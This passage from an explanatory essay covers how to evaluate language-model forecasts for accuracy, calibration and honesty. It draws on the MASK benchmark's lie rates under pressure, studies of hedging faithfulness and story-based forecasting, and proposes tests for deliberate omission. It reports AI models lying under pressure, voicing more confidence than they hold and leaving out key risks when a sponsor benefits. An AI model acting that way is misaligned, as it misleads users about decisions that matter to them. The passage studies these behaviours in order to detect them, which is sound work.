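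Agreement between answers may also be higher than the probability that the forecast is right. If the evidence gives the crown a 70% chance of falling, a sensible model might name a fall as the more likely outcome in all 20 answers. The sampled confidence would then be 100%, even though the forecast has a 70% chance of coming true. Comparing the probabilities in the answers, instead of the predicted outcomes, would avoid this mistake.

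Methods that train models on fact-checks could discourage forecasts. CURE's first stage rewards claims that a checker can verify and lowers the confidence of those without support. Before the deadline, no source can confirm that the crown will fall, so a model trained this way would probably learn to leave the forecast out or give it a low probability, however good the reasons for it. Training on past events, as Chandak and colleagues did for short answers, would provide real outcomes but bring back the problem of leakage.

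Band and colleagues' approach seems the easiest to adapt, because its definition works just as well for questions about the future. An evaluator could save a model's answers about Norland and write a fixed list of questions about the coming year. One group of readers would give probabilities after reading an answer, and a similar group would give them without reading one. Once the deadlines had passed, the evaluator could compare the two groups' Brier scores and ECEs to see whether the answers had made readers better forecasters or only more confident.

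## What the scores can say about honesty

An answer that leaves its readers too confident may still be honest, because a writer can misjudge the evidence and sincerely report that judgment. A Brier score can't distinguish honest errors from dishonest ones, because it measures how far the text's predictions were from what happened, not from what the writer expected.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

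A forecast is accurate if the event turns out as predicted, and a set of forecasts is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events occur. Honesty depends on how the forecast compares with the writer's own view. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone else to believe it. For a forecast, this would mean conveying a probability that differs from one's own estimate, intending the reader to accept it.

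Each of the three can fail while the other two hold:

- **Accuracy.** A writer sincerely gives ten events a probability of 0.6, and six of them happen. Four forecasts were wrong, but the writer was calibrated and honest.
- **Calibration.** Cleo, from the earlier example, gave 0.6 to every event that happened and 0.4 to every event that didn't. If those were her real estimates, she was honest and always leaned the right way, but she was underconfident.
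- **Honesty.** A writer correctly estimates that 50 currencies each have a 90% chance of falling and 50 others a 50% chance. To hide which are which, the writer gives all 100 a probability of 0.7. Seventy fall, so the published forecasts are perfectly calibrated and right as often as honest ones would have been.

The dishonest forecasts about currencies have a worse Brier score, 0.21 instead of 0.17. But an honest writer who couldn't tell the two groups apart would also score 0.21.

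### Four explanations for one bad forecast

Readers put commitment (e), the IMF talks, at 0.95, and the talks never started. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | The model's estimate when someone asks for it separately | What would change the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake: the model's own estimate was also high | About 0.95 | Better evidence about the talks |
| Flat writing: the model was unsure but seldom hedges | Much lower | Perhaps an instruction to express doubt, but not a change of topic or incentive |
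| Convention: the genre or role called for plain statements | Much lower | A request for a different genre, such as a risk assessment instead of a newspaper column |
| Deception: the model conveyed extra confidence to persuade the reader | Much lower | A change in who benefits if the reader believes the forecast |

One comparison can separate a mistake from the other three explanations. To separate those three from each other, an evaluator has to rerun the prompt, changing one thing at a time. The explanations can also overlap. For example, a model playing a salesman may both follow the conventions of the role and mislead a real customer.

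### Comparing three probabilities

The comparison needs three numbers for the same event and deadline:

1. **Implied.** Readers infer a probability from the prose, without access to the other two numbers.
2. **Elicited.** In a new conversation, the evaluator gives the same model the same background information and asks for the probability. It helps to ask several times and in several wordings.
3. **Sampled.** The evaluator runs the original prompt again, say 100 times, and counts how many answers predict the event.

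Suppose the implied probability is 0.95, the elicited one is 0.6, and 55 of the 100 new answers predict talks while the other 45 predict none. The sampled share of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 65%, which is compatible with 0.6 but not with 0.95. The prose therefore implies a much higher probability of talks than the model's other outputs do.

This is good evidence against a simple mistake, because a model that was simply mistaken would have been consistently sure of the talks. It doesn't favour any of the other three explanations or show that 0.6 was the right probability. If 0.6 was right, the flat wording raised the expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.36. The evaluator should repeat the comparison for many forecasts, because a gap on every topic suggests a habit, while a gap that appears only when someone would benefit from it suggests deception.

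Long answers create a further difficulty, because some of them won't mention the talks. Suppose that 55 answers predict talks, 20 predict none and 25 don't address the question. The sampled confidence then depends on how the evaluator treats silence:

| Treatment of the 25 silent answers | Sampled confidence |
|---|---|
| Count them as disagreement | 0.55 |
| Count each as half | 0.675 |
| Leave them out | 0.73 |
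| Count only contradictions against the claim | 0.80 |

Answers can also agree more often than the model's estimate would justify, as in the earlier example of the crown, so strong agreement can't show that confident prose was justified. Frequent contradictions are more informative, because a model that gave the talks a very high probability would rarely predict their absence.

### Whether hedges match a model's own confidence

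Models write flatly so often that it is the likeliest explanation for a gap like the one in (e). The line of research that established this began with Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They compared the decisiveness of an assertion (its implied probability) with the model's confidence, which they measured by how rarely 20 further answers contradicted it. The score for an answer with n assertions is

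faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

For (e), with a decisiveness of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.55, this gives 0.60. But a plain average of these scores overrates models that are usually confident, because they can write without hedging and still be close to their own confidence most of the time. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and gave each bin equal weight. A model that always writes with complete certainty gets about 0.5 on this adjusted score, and so does one that hedges at random.

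Five GPT and Gemini models answered two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, they scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged, even when their answers to the same question conflicted. Instructions to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge answers that varied.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, with 1,000 questions from each dataset. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, they reached only 0.50 to 0.62.

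MetaFaith improves instructions by having a language model draft a system prompt that describes the model being prompted as good at judging its own certainty and gives examples of hedges. On one set of questions, this raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. A version that kept the hedges but left out the description of self-knowledge reached 0.68 to 0.69, so most of the gain came from ordinary advice about hedging. The same was roughly true of the other three models in that comparison.

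Matching hedges to a model's own confidence is different from calibrating them against the facts. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time and states it without hedging matches its own confidence perfectly. Liu and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations between the two properties in most models. Two methods designed to improve factual calibration lowered the adjusted score from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. So an evaluator who finds that a model's hedges fit the outcomes can't assume that they also fit the model's own estimates.

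The measurement is imperfect too. In both studies, a language model judged how decisive each answer sounded. Liu and colleagues report that their judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67, compared with only 0.21 for the 2024 study's scoring method on the same short answers. The 2024 finding about ordinary prompts probably still holds, because answers with no hedges are hard to misjudge.

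Later work has kept the same basic measure. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) applies it sentence by sentence, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training a model on answers with hedges that fit its sampled confidence. Yeh and colleagues found repeated sampling to be the most robust source of confidence they tested, although it takes a lot of computation. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the best current models still typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. These studies mostly used questions with known answers, so scores for forecasts could differ.

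### Testing for lies under pressure

A gap between prose and confidence says nothing about motive, so a test for deception has to give the model a reason to deceive. MASK does this with 1,500 examples, each built around a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that creates pressure to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for a press statement that the truth would spoil.
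2. Ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts. For yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions.
3. Have a language model convert every answer into a value for the fact, such as "above 5%" or "11.4%".
4. Compare the values with a program. If the neutral answers agree with each other but the answer under pressure contradicts them, count a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, record that the model has no belief, and if it avoids the question under pressure, record an evasion.

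A separate comparison of the neutral answers with the truth measures accuracy. A model can therefore be wrong about the poverty rate and still be honest, if it gives the same wrong figure under pressure.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list lie rates for ten of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, lying in 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, and Grok 2 had the highest rate, 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that measures only whether answers are true would have made those models look more honest. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the rates don't describe current ones.

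Two checks support the labels. Human labels matched the automatic ones on 86.4% of 150 examples. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure after GPT-4o had answered and asked it whether its previous statement had been true. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as honest or lying.

MASK's weak point is that it has no test for intent to deceive, which is assumed from the situation. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, including a system prompt that encourages a false story, a request to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and a direct request for disinformation. In such cases the model is also following instructions or playing a role, so MASK doesn't fully separate convention from deception, though people who read the press statement are misled either way.

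MASK also treats beliefs as all or nothing, and it avoids disputed or uncertain matters. A model that gives the IMF talks a 60% chance has no definite belief for a flat "will" to contradict. To adapt the design, an evaluator could tell the model that it works for a bank, and vary only which outcome helps the bank sell bonds. The prompt shouldn't ask for exaggeration or supply new evidence about the talks. These invented results would point strongly to deception:

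| What helps the bank | Implied by the prose | Elicited separately |
|---|---|---|
| Clients expect talks | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Clients expect no talks | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A mistake or a habit of flat writing wouldn't follow the bank's interests in this way. If the implied probability were 0.95 in all three rows, flat writing would be the better explanation.

### Predictions told as stories

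Some researchers get predictions from a model by asking it for fiction. For *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) tested two versions of ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. The models' training data officially ended in September 2021, and the prompts asked about events in 2022, either directly or through a story. The direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked who was most likely to win. The narrative prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two assistants ran each prompt 50 times.

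| Award and actual winner | ChatGPT-4, direct | ChatGPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture, *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

Much of the difference comes from direct answers that named nobody or several people, whereas a story has to name a winner. For best actor, the direct prompt produced a single name in only about 26 of 100 trials, and 19 of those correctly named Will Smith. The success rate among those trials was therefore 73%, much closer to the story's 97%.

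The 100 trials also measure how consistently the model told the story, not how well it predicts, because they covered only five awards, all from one ceremony. ChatGPT-3.5 was consistently wrong about one of them, giving Kotsur's award to J. K. Simmons 83% of the time. Pham and Cunningham checked for leaked knowledge by asking about basketball results, lottery numbers and box-office figures from 2022, which the models got wrong. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out that some news of the Oscars reached the models in later training.

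The results from their economic prompts are the clearest reason not to treat a story as a statement of belief. When they asked directly for inflation and unemployment rates, both models refused every time. When they asked for a scene in which an economist lectures to students about the past year's figures, the models supplied numbers, but the inflation rates were mostly wrong. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, ChatGPT-4's inflation figures were much closer to what consumers had expected in surveys, though often still below actual inflation. Adding the fact that Russia had invaded Ukraine to the prompt made the figures less accurate.

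The inflation rate doesn't depend on who announces it, so if the stories had reflected one underlying estimate, changing the speaker shouldn't have changed the numbers. The model may have had better information about how Powell talks, or the role may have led it to use its economic knowledge more fully. Pham and Cunningham suggest that stories get around restrictions on making predictions, or that something in storytelling helps, but they describe this as speculation.

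Janna Lu got the opposite result in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, with newer models and far more events. Lu gave 12 models the same news summaries for 334 questions from Metaculus and collected five predictions per question with each kind of prompt. The narrative version asked for a script, set the day after the event should have happened, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the result and the probability their models had given it. Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script:

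| Model | Brier score, direct | Brier score, script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

On another 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news in advance, 10 of the 12 models again did worse with the script. The exceptions were the two Qwen3 models, the smaller of which improved from 0.215 to 0.179.

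But the experiment changed more than the genre. The direct prompt told the model to start from base rates and weigh arguments on both sides. The script had to be under 150 words, and its prompt said that the forecasters' models were "NEVER wrong". Lu added this because the characters otherwise sometimes admitted to a bad forecast. A forecaster who already knows the result and is never wrong is a poor source of intermediate probabilities such as 0.6. Still, the scripts weren't always overconfident. For both Claude models, events given a probability of about 50% happened about 80% of the time.

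Together, the two studies show that framing a forecast as fiction can greatly change the prediction, for better or worse, but not that stories reveal what a model really expects. A story may include whatever makes a good scene, and it normally has one ending, even if the writer thinks several are possible. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the further possibility that a model never trained on text from the future may treat any text with a future date as fiction.

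An evaluator can score stories as a forecasting method by treating the share of stories with each ending as a probability. Changing the speaker or plot is a useful test, because an ending that changes with them can't be a stable estimate of the event. But if the user asked for fiction, a character's claim that "the IMF talks opened in June" isn't a false statement by the model. The same claim could mislead a user who asked for a forecast and got a story that looked like one.

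### Whether an elicited number is a belief

Comparing the three probabilities seems to rest on the assumption that the elicited number is closer to what the model believes than the prose is. A sceptic can object that both are just text the model wrote in response to different prompts. If the number also changes with the wording of the question, there is little reason to treat it as the model's real view.

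Consistency checks show that this often happens. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models about logically related events in separate queries and tested the answers against ten rules. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, and two paraphrases of a question should get the same answer. They measured each violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives p to an event and q to its negation, the violation is

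v = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

This is zero when p + q = 1. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation rule on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions from news articles. It failed the paraphrase rule about as often.

Suppose the model gives the IMF talks a probability of 0.6, but gives 0.55 when asked whether there will be no talks. The violation is 0.023, so the model fails the check. Its second answer implies a 45% chance of talks, so the evaluator should report the elicited probability as a range from 0.45 to 0.6. The prose implies a probability of 0.95, which is still far above that range, so an inconsistency of this size doesn't explain the gap between the prose and the elicited probability.

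Other studies disagree about how serious the problem is:

- *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that one Qwen model violated the negation rule by 0.293 when the researchers took the probabilities from its first token, and by 0.122 when it stated them in words. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as the question.
- In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), no model satisfied four rules of coherence in more than about 0.2% of cases. But the test required almost exact agreement, so it counted tiny deviations as failures.
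- *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simpler checks, which compare the probabilities of different outcomes of the same event.

The results may differ partly because models can more easily be consistent within a conversation than across several. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats the two kinds of consistency as separate tests, and only consistency across conversations would suggest that the model has one stable set of probabilities.

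Consistency isn't enough to establish a belief either. A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, but this didn't reliably make them more accurate. Across models, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation varied by rule. With the betting measure, it was 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities on questions from forecasting sites, and −0.36 for the negation rule on questions from news articles. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that training can make a model's probabilities more coherent, so consistent probabilities could be a product of that training.

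The best reply to the sceptic is to claim less. Ren and colleagues define a belief as an answer that stays consistent across related questions when nothing pushes the model to lie. If the answers conflict, they don't count a lie. An evaluator can likewise call the elicited number an estimate only if it stays consistent when the question is reworded. Even if the evaluator makes no claim about belief, the comparison shows that a user would get very different impressions of the same event depending on how they asked.

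### When asking changes the answer

A related objection is that the estimate may not have existed until someone asked for it. When asked for a probability, a model often considers base rates and counterarguments. If it wrote the Norland passage without considering these, it reached 0.6 through further thought and can't have been hiding that estimate when it wrote the passage.

The evaluator can test whether the original statement was careless by having the model reason about the talks before it writes the passage. If the new version hedges, the original was probably careless. If the model reaches a probability of 0.6 in its reasoning and still states flatly that there will be talks, carelessness is a poor explanation. Sampled answers also help, because they come from the original prompt, without a question about probability.

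If the evaluator asks in the same conversation, the model may defend what it has already written. One of MASK's six kinds of pressure tests whether models repeat an earlier falsehood. Asking in a new conversation avoids this but loses the context, so the evaluator needs to include relevant information from the original conversation, such as a news report the user mentioned about the talks. Otherwise, the two probabilities will rest on different evidence.

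### Misleading without a false claim

A text can leave readers with a false impression even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a saver asks whether to keep money in a Norland bank, and a model replies:

> The central bank raised rates in January, and the crown gained 2% last week. Deposits are insured up to 50,000 crowns.

All of this could be accurate, and an extractor would find nothing to mark as false. But suppose the same model, when asked directly, gives a 50% chance that the government will limit withdrawals by summer. Then the answer has left out what the saver most needed to know. MASK wouldn't detect this omission, because Ren and colleagues deliberately limited it to explicit falsehoods.

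To detect omissions, an evaluator has to start from the reader's decision instead of the text. The fixed list of questions and the two groups of readers described earlier would work, with questions about events that matter to the saver. If the model's own estimate of the chance of withdrawal limits is 50%, and readers who haven't seen the answer say 30% while those who have say 10%, the answer has moved its readers further from the model's estimate.

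Such a gap doesn't prove an intention to mislead. Every answer leaves things out, and the model might mention the limits if it had more space or a clearer question. The evaluator can ask for the three biggest risks to the deposit, then repeat the original question with and without a system prompt from a bank that wants to keep its depositors. If the model lists withdrawal limits among the risks but leaves them out of its answer to the original question only when given the bank's prompt, the omission looks deliberate.

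Vague wording can mislead in a similar way. If the model's estimate is 90% but it writes that withdrawals "may be affected", the sentence is hard to prove false, and a scorer would probably annul it. Some savers will read it as a serious warning and others as routine caution. As long as the event is definite, the evaluator can still compare the readers' probabilities with the model's estimate. If readers average 40%, the sentence has conveyed less than half of the estimated risk, even though a fact-checker could find no error in it.
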